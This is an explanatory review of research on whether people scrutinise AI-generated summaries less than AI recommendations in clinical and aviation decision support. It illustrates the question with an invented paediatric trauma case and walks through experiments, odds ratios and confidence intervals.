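# How people scrutinise AI recommendations and AI-generated summaries in decision support

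## What AI recommendations and AI summaries are, and how scrutiny is measured

Decision-support software helps a person make a choice, such as which treatment to give a patient, but leaves the choice to them. Some of this software recommends an answer, while some only gathers and summarises what is known about the case. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some clinicians in a trauma experiment questioned recommendations but treated summaries as plain information. Yet a summary leaves things out, and those omissions can push a reader toward one decision as surely as a recommendation can.

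An invented case illustrates the difference. A nine-year-old girl arrives in an emergency department after falling onto the handlebars of her bicycle. Her pulse is 138 beats a minute, which is fast for her age, and it has risen since the ambulance crew first took it. Her blood pressure is normal at 104/62. She is awake and talking, and her belly hurts. Nobody has scanned her abdomen yet. The team has to decide whether to give her blood. Her signs are ambiguous because pain and fright can raise a child's pulse, but a child who is bleeding internally can keep a normal blood pressure for some time before it drops.

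Software with access to this record could put a recommendation on the screen: "Give blood." It could also show a structured display, which lays the findings out as fields, flags and trends:

| Finding | Latest value | Flag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 138 | High | Rising |
| Blood pressure | 104/62 | Normal | Steady |
| Consciousness | Awake, talking | Normal | Steady |
| Abdomen | Painful | Abnormal | No earlier value |

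Or a large language model could write a prose summary: "Nine-year-old girl, awake and talking after a bicycle fall. Blood pressure normal at 104/62. Pulse 138, with abdominal pain."

The display and the prose contain only true statements and no instructions, but neither mentions that the scan has not been done. The display leaves this out because its layout has one row per finding, so there is no row for a test that nobody has done. The prose also opens with the reassuring facts and omits the rise in the pulse.

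### Two forms of output

An AI recommendation is output that suggests an action or answer, which the decision maker can accept or reject. Examples are "give blood" and "probable injury to the spleen", which counts because a diagnosis is an answer. An AI summary selects, orders and condenses information without recommending an action. Some researchers, including Mastrianni and colleagues, call this information synthesis.

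Risk scores are hard to classify as either recommendations or summaries. "Medium risk of needing blood" doesn't specify an action, but it comes close to answering the team's question. One emergency physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed while designing their displays objected to this wording, asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In their experiment, they showed risk predictions alongside the recommendations but not on the display that had only a synthesis.

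Both forms are in use or under study. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a scoping review, found two main categories in seven studies of language models as decision support, extracting and summarising information and making direct clinical recommendations. Emergency departments use "one-liners", single sentences that condense a patient's history and presentation. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared one-liners by language models with one-liners by physicians for 99 real visits, without knowing which was which.

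The distinction between recommendations and summaries is older than language models. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, used it to describe partial automation in general. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. For the injured girl, a monitor that reads her pulse automates acquisition. Software that flags 138 as high and works out the trend automates analysis. Software that recommends "Give blood" automates the selection of an action, and a pump that started the transfusion by itself would automate carrying it out.

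Researchers still use this scheme. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software that checks patients' medication lists, classifies compiling the list as acquisition, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and resolving them as decision selection.

AI summaries automate analysis, but much of their effect on the reader comes from automating acquisition. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on the fairness of automated judging, describes the levels of automation at the acquisition stage. At the low level, the computer gathers and displays material and offers filtering. At the next level, it also highlights what is relevant. At the high level, it filters and prioritises what the human sees, and at full automation it does so without displaying any information. The prose summary of the girl's record belongs at the high level because software has chosen and ranked the findings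 before the doctor reads them. The doctor still chooses the action without automation, so a system can control most of the information behind a decision that it leaves to the human.

Many products show AI recommendations and AI summaries together. US regulators use the term "clinical decision support" for both. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), which reproduces the January 2026 guidance of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists patient data summaries and diagnostic support among these tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's reading of that guidance, describes software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for the patient's report, along with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules against such software if, among other conditions,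 a healthcare provider stays involved.

This mixing affects how experiments should be interpreted. When one group sees a summary and another sees the same summary with a recommendation added, the comparison measures the effect of adding the recommendation, but not the effect of showing a recommendation such as "Give blood" on its own.

European device law faces a related problem because it uses intended purpose to separate software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that an AI system's practical influence depends on how people behave when they use it. A manufacturer can sincerely intend a display only to inform, but doctors may still do whatever it makes look obvious, so its influence has to be measured.

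### Trusting, checking, moving and being right

Studies of AI advice often use "trust" or "reliance" for several different things. Suppose the girl's doctor says afterwards that she has little faith in the software. She had been inclined to wait, but when "Give blood" appeared she changed her mind without opening the underlying record. The scan later shows a torn spleen, so blood was the right call. A study that recorded only her stated distrust, her failure to check, her switch to the software's answer or the correctness of her decision would give a badly incomplete picture.

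People's stated trust is the easiest evidence to collect, through ratings, rankings and interviews. It measures attitudes, and the example of the doctor above shows how much attitudes can differ from behaviour.

Scrutiny is what a person does to test an output before using it, such as opening the source, comparing the output with their own view or looking for errors. Software can record some of these actions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure in which key details link back to the source documents, and clicks on such links can be counted. Click counts miss comparisons that readers make in their heads. Researchers sometimes add a task to check whether people are paying attention. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted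 before they could continue. This confirms that they read the explanation, but they could complete the task without questioning it.

Whether the source of advice appears to matter can also depend on whether a study measures changed answers or correct ones. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants answered questions, received advice from either an AI or other humans, and could then change their answers. AI advice prompted more changes on tasks about art, cities and census data. Human advice prompted more changes on a task about sarcasm, but the change in accuracy on that task was identical for the two groups.

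Over-reliance means following an AI output when it is wrong. Agreement with a wrong output does not prove that the output influenced the decision. A doctor who gives blood after an AI mistakenly recommends it may have decided to do so before seeing the recommendation. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what she would have done without it.

The term "over-reliance" is harder to apply to summaries. If a summary falsely reported a clear scan and the doctor sent the girl home because of it, that would be over-reliance in the ordinary sense. The prose summary above is incomplete but contains no false statements. If a doctor sent the girl home because of it, someone would have to decide what a complete summary should have included before calling this one "wrong".

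### Weight of advice, and why summaries have no such score

To measure movement, many experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor system. The participant studies a problem and gives a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the standard score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

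$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor first estimates the girl's blood loss at 100 millilitres, the software estimates 160, and the doctor settles on 120. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 20/60, or about 0.33, meaning the doctor moved a third of the way towards the advice. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting the advice. The score is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if the doctor overshoots it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

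The score doesn't measure whether she gave the software's advice the right weight. If the true loss was 160 millilitres, 0.33 was too little, and if it was 90 millilitres, she would have done better to ignore the software.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives an idea of realistic weights, using a closely related statistical estimate. When people making forecasts saw advice only from an "enterprise AI", the weight on that advice was 0.65. When they saw advice from both the enterprise AI and a personal AI, the weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast. The researchers could divide the influence this finely because every input was a number.

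In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give blood, people can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often they switch. People can switch toward the advice only when it contradicts their first answer, so *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only in those cases. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. The drawback was that participants learned to treat the appearance of advice as a sign of disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* also asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, which can reveal doubts too small to change the answer.

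A weakness of all these designs is that having to commit to an answer first prompts people to think. Earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review found that this can lower acceptance of both good and bad AI recommendations. The scores may therefore reflect more caution than a doctor would show when seeing the recommendation straight away.

Weight of advice cannot be calculated for a summary, because the formula requires a recommended value. A doctor may change her mind after reading "pulse 138, with abdominal pain", but that summary recommends no value against which to measure the change.

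To measure a summary's influence, researchers have to compare readers. They write two summaries of the same record and randomly assign each reader to one. Here is a second true summary of the girl: "Nine-year-old girl with a blow to the abdomen. Pulse 138 and rising. No abdominal scan yet. Blood pressure 104/62." Suppose 40 of 100 doctors who read the earlier version order blood, and 60 of 100 who read this one do. Because the patient is the same and the doctors were assigned at random, a gap too large to be due to chance comes from the selection of facts, their order and the wording.

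This method measures a difference between groups, so it cannot identify which doctors the wording swayed. It also cannot show which group decided better unless somebody knows whether the girl was bleeding. Comparing a summary with no summary would not isolate the effect of the summary's emphasis, because any benefit from saving reading time would be mixed in with it.

### Reading the results

Many of these studies are vignette experiments, in which participants decide about written or filmed cases instead of real ones. This lets researchers give every participant the same case and plant an error in it. But the decisions don't affect real people, and participants may have no full record to open, even if they would have opened one at work.

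Studies often report results for right-or-wrong decisions as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of incorrect ones. If 60 of 100 decisions are correct without support, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If 70 of 100 are correct with support, the odds are 70/30, or about 2.33. The odds ratio is the odds with support divided by the odds without it, here about 1.56. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the odds were better with support. In this example the share of correct decisions rose only from 60% to 70%, so a ratio of 1.56 does not mean that decisions were 56% more likely to be correct.

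A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the figures just given, treating each decision as independent, the interval runs from about 0.87 to 2.79. It includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the study has not shown that the support helped, though it has not ruled out a large benefit either. With ten times as many decisions and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 1.29 to 1.87, which excludes 1, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference.

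## The case for giving information without a recommendation

One argument for leaving out recommendations is that they can change how people reach decisions. Without one, the injured girl's doctor might guess that the girl is bleeding internally, then look for findings that fit the guess or count against it. Once "Give blood" appears on the screen, the doctor can switch to the easier task of finding reasons why the software is right. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, call this backward reasoning, because the person works from an answer back to the facts. In forward reasoning, the doctor would start from the patient and use her own expertise to reach an answer. They write that systems that jump to a recommendation "only support the very end of the decision-making".

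Information-driven support, as Mastrianni and colleagues call it, brings evidence together so that people can test their own hypotheses. Supporters expect it to reduce over-reliance, since it gives no answer to follow, and to leave professionals more in charge. In one study that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred synthesised information to risk scores that could challenge their authority. The study did not measure whether the information improved the physicians' decisions.

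### Status displays and command displays

Long before language models existed, aviation researchers tested a version of this idea on icing, which changes how an aircraft handles. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a "smart icing system", surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But pilots cannot always see every surface, such as the tailplane at night, and they only look if they already suspect a problem.

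The software would use sensor readings to estimate how badly ice was affecting the aircraft, and the team considered two ways to present the result. A status display describes the icing and leaves the crew to decide how to respond. A command display recommends a response, so the crew doesn't have to work one out from the diagnosis. The status display resembles the table of findings in the injured girl's case, and the command display resembles "Give blood".

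Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, used a simulator to compare status displays, which give information, with command displays, which recommend an action. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in icing conditions, and the researchers made the system's information wrong on some of them. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display performed worse than those without one. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

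Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields, including medicine. Extending the result to medicine is an inference, because the experiment tested only pilots, nine in each group. It supports the claim that a wrong command is more harmful than a wrong description. Wrong descriptions were still harmful, since pilots with a wrong status display would have done better with no aid. Those descriptions were false, and the experiment did not test displays that are accurate but leave out an important reading.

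### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023) gives the fullest modern statement of this view in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer. Miller reports that only three people preferred Bluster when he put the choice to an audience of more than 100.

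That vote is weak evidence of what people would do with real software. Miller himself cites experiments on designs that forced participants to think. These designs reduced over-reliance slightly but did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked them least.

Miller objects that recommendations "take control from human decision makers, limiting their agency", and make people fixate on one possibility. He thinks adding an explanation doesn't fix this, because the explanation is there to justify the recommendation. It may show why the software chose A over B, but it gives a doctor who suspects B no evidence for B. He also thinks cognitive forcing, which for example makes people decide before they see the AI's answer, doesn't fix the problem, and compares it to Bluster pausing before speaking.

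The argument rests on a theory about good reasoning. When people meet something puzzling, they think of possible causes, judge how plausible each one is, settle on the best and revise it if new evidence turns up. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

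Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, is meant to help with that last habit. His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The software first sets aside the unlikely ones, leaving melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, but does not indicate which is most likely. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, and the software lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, it has a certain colour, there is scarring, it sometimes bleeds) and against it (the shape is asymmetrical, it itches, its colour changed recently). She can then get similar lists for melanoma, or compare the evidence for different diagnoses, before adding her own knowledge and deciding.

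For the injured girl, the doctor might pick "bleeding into the abdomen". The doctor would then see the blow, the pain and the rising pulse as evidence for it, and the normal blood pressure as evidence against it. In the prose summary, by contrast, the software selects one set of facts without any input about what the doctor suspects. Here the software still determines which diagnoses stay on the shortlist and what counts as evidence. If it drops the true diagnosis at the start, the doctor has to think of it unaided.

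Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in bulk. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, repeats the point about effort and adds that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation. The injured girl's case meets only some of Miller's conditions, because the stakes are very high but a team that suspects internal bleeding has little time to explore hypotheses.

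### Testing evaluative AI

To test the idea, researchers need a way to generate evidence for and against each hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a finding $x$, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pulse as high as the girl's occurs in 60% of injured children who are bleeding internally and 20% of those who are not. The weight is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10, and a positive weight means the finding supports the hypothesis. If 70% of bleeding children and 90% of the others have normal blood pressure, the weight of that finding is log(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25, which counts slightly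 against the hypothesis. If the findings are independent, their weights can be added. The total here is 0.85, which multiplies the odds of bleeding by about 2.3. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same method to images, with a demonstration that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

In the experiment, Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, given six features such as its age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they had to work out which price it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction, which is the condition closest to evaluative AI. The model was wrong about half the houses.

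| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The group that saw evidence on all three prices had the best Brier score, a measure that improves when people are confident when right and unsure when wrong. The margin was small but statistically significant, and the group took no longer than the others. The effect on over-reliance was large, a fall of about 20 percentage points. "Over-reliance" is a loose term here, since people who never saw the prediction could only agree with it by following the evidence or by coincidence.

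The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with people who saw the prediction, those who saw evidence on all three prices agreed with wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often and departed from right ones about 7 points more often. That reduces errors overall when half the predictions are wrong, as they were in this experiment. If the same rates applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, hiding the prediction would prevent about two errors and cause about six in every 100 decisions. These figures are rough, because people might treat a better model differently, but a 50% failure rate was bound to favour the design that makes people less likely to follow the model.

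Le and colleagues then asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when it was evenly balanced, as Miller would hope. But for one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". This one-sided evidence, which the researchers call deceptive, led everyone in that group to choose medium, although nobody had recommended it and the correct answer was high.

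The group who saw evidence without knowing what it supported did badly for a different reason. They tended to ignore the evidence and go by the features of the house. An earlier experiment, Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), had found explanations useful without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues, one of whom is Gajos, report that crowdworkers making decisions about nutrition learned more with these explanations than with no AI, but learned nothing extra when they got a recommendation after making their own decision. The interpretation is that people had to think about an explanation that came without an answer.

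Le and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the nutrition explanations led more directly to the answer. If so, leaving out the recommendation helps only when readers can tell what the information is relevant to. Learning is also a separate outcome from deciding well, so a hospital might value software that improves its doctors' skills over the years even though those later gains don't help the patients they are treating now.

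### Helping pilots before they need to decide

An icing alert or a list of diagnoses is used once there is a problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues argue that support should start earlier, because experts prepare for decisions long before they make them. They studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilots must choose another airport. Even on an uneventful flight, pilots monitor conditions at nearby airports in case they need to divert.

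Zhang and colleagues' "continuous support" lists the surrounding airports throughout the flight and marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. In an emergency, the pilot enters what has happened and the system updates the markings. For example, a 16-knot crosswind may be a minor concern normally but critical after an engine failure. The system never recommends an airport. Zhang and colleagues call this general approach process-oriented support. They also describe a similar system in medicine, which directs pathologists to the parts of an image that might contain a tumour without revealing the model's prediction.

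In their experiment, 32 professional pilots each used one of four versions: continuous support, recommendations of up to three airports that appeared only in an emergency, a combination of the two, or a plain table of airports. The pilots thought aloud through three emergencies in a flight simulator. In one, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover, its usual alternative. The other flights bound for Hamburg would also be going to Hanover, but the software did not account for traffic.

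The pilots' spoken comments give some support to the argument about backward reasoning. After an engine failure, eight pilots with recommendations considered the first few airports in the table, which were the ones the AI recommended, and only two came up with their own options. With continuous support, three considered the first few and six came up with their own. But when Hamburg closed, the same number of pilots, eight, came up with their own options in each of the three versions with AI support, whether or not it included recommendations. The researchers had encouraged the pilots to think beyond the display and had told them that the AI ignored anything not in the table. Pilots on a real flight might not have this in mind.

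Layout can also narrow a choice. In the medical emergency, six of the pilots with continuous support considered only the first airport in the table, which the system sorted by flying time by default. Starting with the nearest airport is sensible when a passenger is having a heart attack, but a table sorted by something less relevant could have narrowed the pilots' choice in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues report that continuous support helped pilots think further beyond the system's limits, and that pilots decided faster when this support included recommendations. The faster decisions complicate the case for leaving recommendations out. A pilot who has been following the situation for an hour has her own view to compare with the AI's answer, so whether someone has thought about the problem before seeing a recommendation may matter more than whether the software gives one.

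### Reasoning cues

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat a display as a set of separate pieces of AI information, or cues, each of which can influence a decision in its own way. A recommended plan is only one such cue. Others include the unusual features of a case and what other clinicians have done. The researchers argue that conventional tools are most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least, and that on hard cases experts need help with the reasoning itself.

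They studied the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can give fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure, and may later have to remove excess fluid. Guidelines leave much of this to their judgement. In one prototype, the doctor selects a plan and the software shows the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan, along with how often similar patients received it. The figures change if she selects a different plan. This is close to what Prudence would do, since the software responds to the doctor's proposal without making one of its own.

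The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding about complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case or consider alternatives, while others led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it suited the decision they were facing and added something they didn't already know. The study examined how physicians reasoned and what they found useful, so it doesn't show whether any of the cues would improve treatment. It does suggest that "information" is too broad a category to judge as safe or unsafe as a whole.

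### Recommendations and flags in a mental health emergency

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison between telling people what to do and telling them what the software has detected, in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. In 2021 they recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

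The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim, so the rest of the story could not explain a difference in how often people called the police. One group decided without AI. The others got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men.

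Half of the AI groups received this advice as a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest received it as a descriptive flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and saw no flag when the model favoured medical help. This table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for an African-American or Muslim man.

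| | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
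| Non-experts, Muslim | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a clear bias, although Adam and colleagues point out that stating a man's race or religion so openly may have made people more careful. Biased recommendations, unlike biased flags, produced a bias in both groups, and clinical experience gave no obvious protection.

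The clinicians' results on race are weak evidence that the wording mattered. Their ratio was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags. Only the first interval excludes 1, but that doesn't show that the two ratios differ from each other. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.4, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4, so chance could account for the gap. The same calculation for religion gives about 1.9, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.3, which is stronger evidence.

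Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that people would do so:

| | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

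People followed recommendations but mostly did not follow flags. The exception was clinicians using the unbiased model, who followed its flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for police help so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable.

Adam and colleagues take these figures to show that flags leave people room to correct a faulty model. Another possible reading is that the flags were safe for non-experts mainly because they had little influence, since non-experts showed no clear response to the good model's flags either. People who ignore flags also miss good advice. The two formats differed in more than wording, because a recommendation always names an action, while a flag appears only when the model predicts a risk.

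The case for information depends on readers weighing it for themselves. This experiment made that easy because all participants could read the whole call summary and compare any flag with it. A descriptive flag adds a single statement about one risk to a summary that the software did not write. An AI-generated summary would have replaced the one participants read. If it had kept the man's shouting but left out that he was alone and asking for help, a clinician could have weighed every sentence carefully and still sent the police.

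## The case that summaries escape the scrutiny recommendations get

People may scrutinise a summary less carefully than a recommendation. After testing both forms with trauma doctors, Mastrianni and colleagues wrote that providers "may be more critical of recommendations than information synthesis". If they are right, a hospital that removes recommendations such as "Give blood" from the screen may also remove a doctor's main reason to question what the software shows.

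The experiment behind this suggestion was designed to measure something else, namely whether the two forms helped people make correct decisions.

### The trauma experiment

Doctors who lead resuscitation teams at Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., must decide quickly, with limited information, whether an injured child needs blood or brain surgery. Mastrianni and colleagues began by asking 19 physicians there what a decision-support display should show. Seventeen wanted recommended interventions, and 15 wanted the patient information that the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed, although a doctor would need to know this to judge how far to trust a recommendation or a summary.

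The researchers then built 12 vignettes from real children's records, using statistical models to find cases that were hard to judge. For decisions about blood, two physicians independently reviewed each chart to establish the right answer, and the team dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. For decisions about brain surgery, the team treated whatever the child had received as the right answer, so a surgeon's mistake would have counted as correct.

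In each vignette, a recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The recordings lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants could answer until 30 seconds after the recording ended. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency physicians, critical care physicians and one nurse practitioner, from six hospital systems. The researchers discarded one person's answers because of technical problems. The other 34 each made two decisions in each of 12 vignettes, 816 in total.

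Each participant had no AI support in three vignettes, an AI summary in three, and an AI summary with recommendations in six. The summary was a structured display that filled in as the voice spoke, highlighting abnormal findings and marking changes in vital signs in colour. The recommendations, one about blood and one about brain surgery, appeared with risk predictions after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

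| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Summary with recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Summary with recommendations against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the summary with recommendations clearly beat having no AI. Its advantage was larger for decisions the models had rated borderline, with an odds ratio of 2.23 (1.29–3.87). These results don't establish that recommendations help and summaries don't, because the interval for the direct comparison in the last row includes 1. The estimate for the summary alone is also imprecise, because it comes from 204 decisions, half as many as the combination had. Its interval runs up to 1.98, so the summary alone could have helped as much as the combination did.

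### What people did when the recommendation appeared

In 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation condition, participants answered and moved on to the next vignette before the recommendations appeared, so some of the benefit may have come from something else. When people settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking, they were right 64% of the time in this condition and 55% of the time with the summary alone, although the two displays worked the same way up to that point. The researchers counted anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation as answering later, which could explain part of this gap, and chance could explain the rest.

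Participants seem to have been selective about the recommendations they did see. When a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen a wrong answer, they corrected their answer in 15 of 66 decisions (23%). When a wrong recommendation appeared after they had chosen the right answer, they abandoned their answer in only 2 of 31 (6%). We would expect this pattern if people tested recommendations against the case, though the numbers are small. Their caution also meant that they kept 51 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation.

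Over-reliance was rare. In 34 decisions, participants ended with the wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. In 26 of these, they had already chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation, so at most eight can have come from following it.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe planting errors only in the recommendations, and they report no vignette in which the summary stated something false. The experiment therefore measured how often people went along with wrong recommendations, but it has no matching figure for wrong summaries.

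### What the participants wrote afterwards

The claim about scrutiny comes from a questionnaire at the end. Eighteen participants wrote that they had considered the recommendations, and 12 wrote that they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon trusted colleagues' advice, knowing how they had been trained, but did not know how the AI had been trained.

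Participants often mentioned bias and over-reliance when asked what would concern them about recommendations in real practice. They had fewer concerns about the summary, which came from the same system. One surgical resident thought it should be "pretty objective". The same resident had warned that doctors quickly start to anchor on the AI without realising it, and that a junior might be afraid to go against it. Apparently the resident did not have the same worry about the summary.

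A few participants were more suspicious and thought the summary could be incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Another surgical resident pointed out that it could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". A critical care fellow described using the summary to check their own logic while listening to the case. That is sensible, but it uses the summary as the standard for judging the doctor's reasoning, and scrutiny would also involve judging the summary.

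These comments record attitudes, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone compared the summary with what the voice had said, so it is unknown whether the people who called it objective checked it less. The questions about concerns were optional, and a participant who left one blank may have been in a hurry rather than unconcerned. The questionnaire also asked people to estimate the accuracy of the recommendations but not of the summary, which could have prompted them to think about errors only in the recommendations.

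The participants may also have been right to worry less about the summaries. The system's recommendations had been wrong a quarter of the time, while the summary display repeated findings they had just heard aloud, so it was sensible to trust the more accurate display. To show that people scrutinise summaries too little, an experiment would need summaries that fail as often as the recommendations do, with equally serious consequences.

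Participants could have caught one weakness in the summary. It showed whether each finding was normal but omitted information the team had not yet collected, which in the injured girl's case would be the scan. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displaying such gaps might have prompted people to consider waiting for more information.

The study's design limits how widely the claim applies. The summary was a structured display, so the comments don't show how doctors would treat a paragraph written by a language model, which might seem more like a colleague's opinion. The recommendations also came last, when most people already had their own answer to compare them with.

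### Why a summary might get less scrutiny

The simplest explanation is that a doctor can compare a recommendation with her own plan. If she intends to wait and the screen shows "Give blood", she notices the conflict at once. A summary such as "Pulse 138, with abdominal pain" is compatible with either choice, so she has nothing to disagree with. Mastrianni and colleagues think their recommendations worked this way, by challenging early decisions that people had made on little information. The comments about stopping to think and the 15 corrected answers support this view.

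The same explanation predicts that doctors will give little scrutiny to a recommendation they already agree with. In 27 decisions, participants had already chosen a wrong answer when the AI recommended the same one, and they changed only one of those answers. So disagreement may be what prompts scrutiny, and a summary can also disagree with a doctor. For example, a summary that opened with "Pulse 138 and rising" would challenge a doctor who had decided to wait. The experiment did not include summaries designed to challenge people, and Mastrianni and colleagues accept that other kinds of summary might prompt as much reflection as a recommendation.

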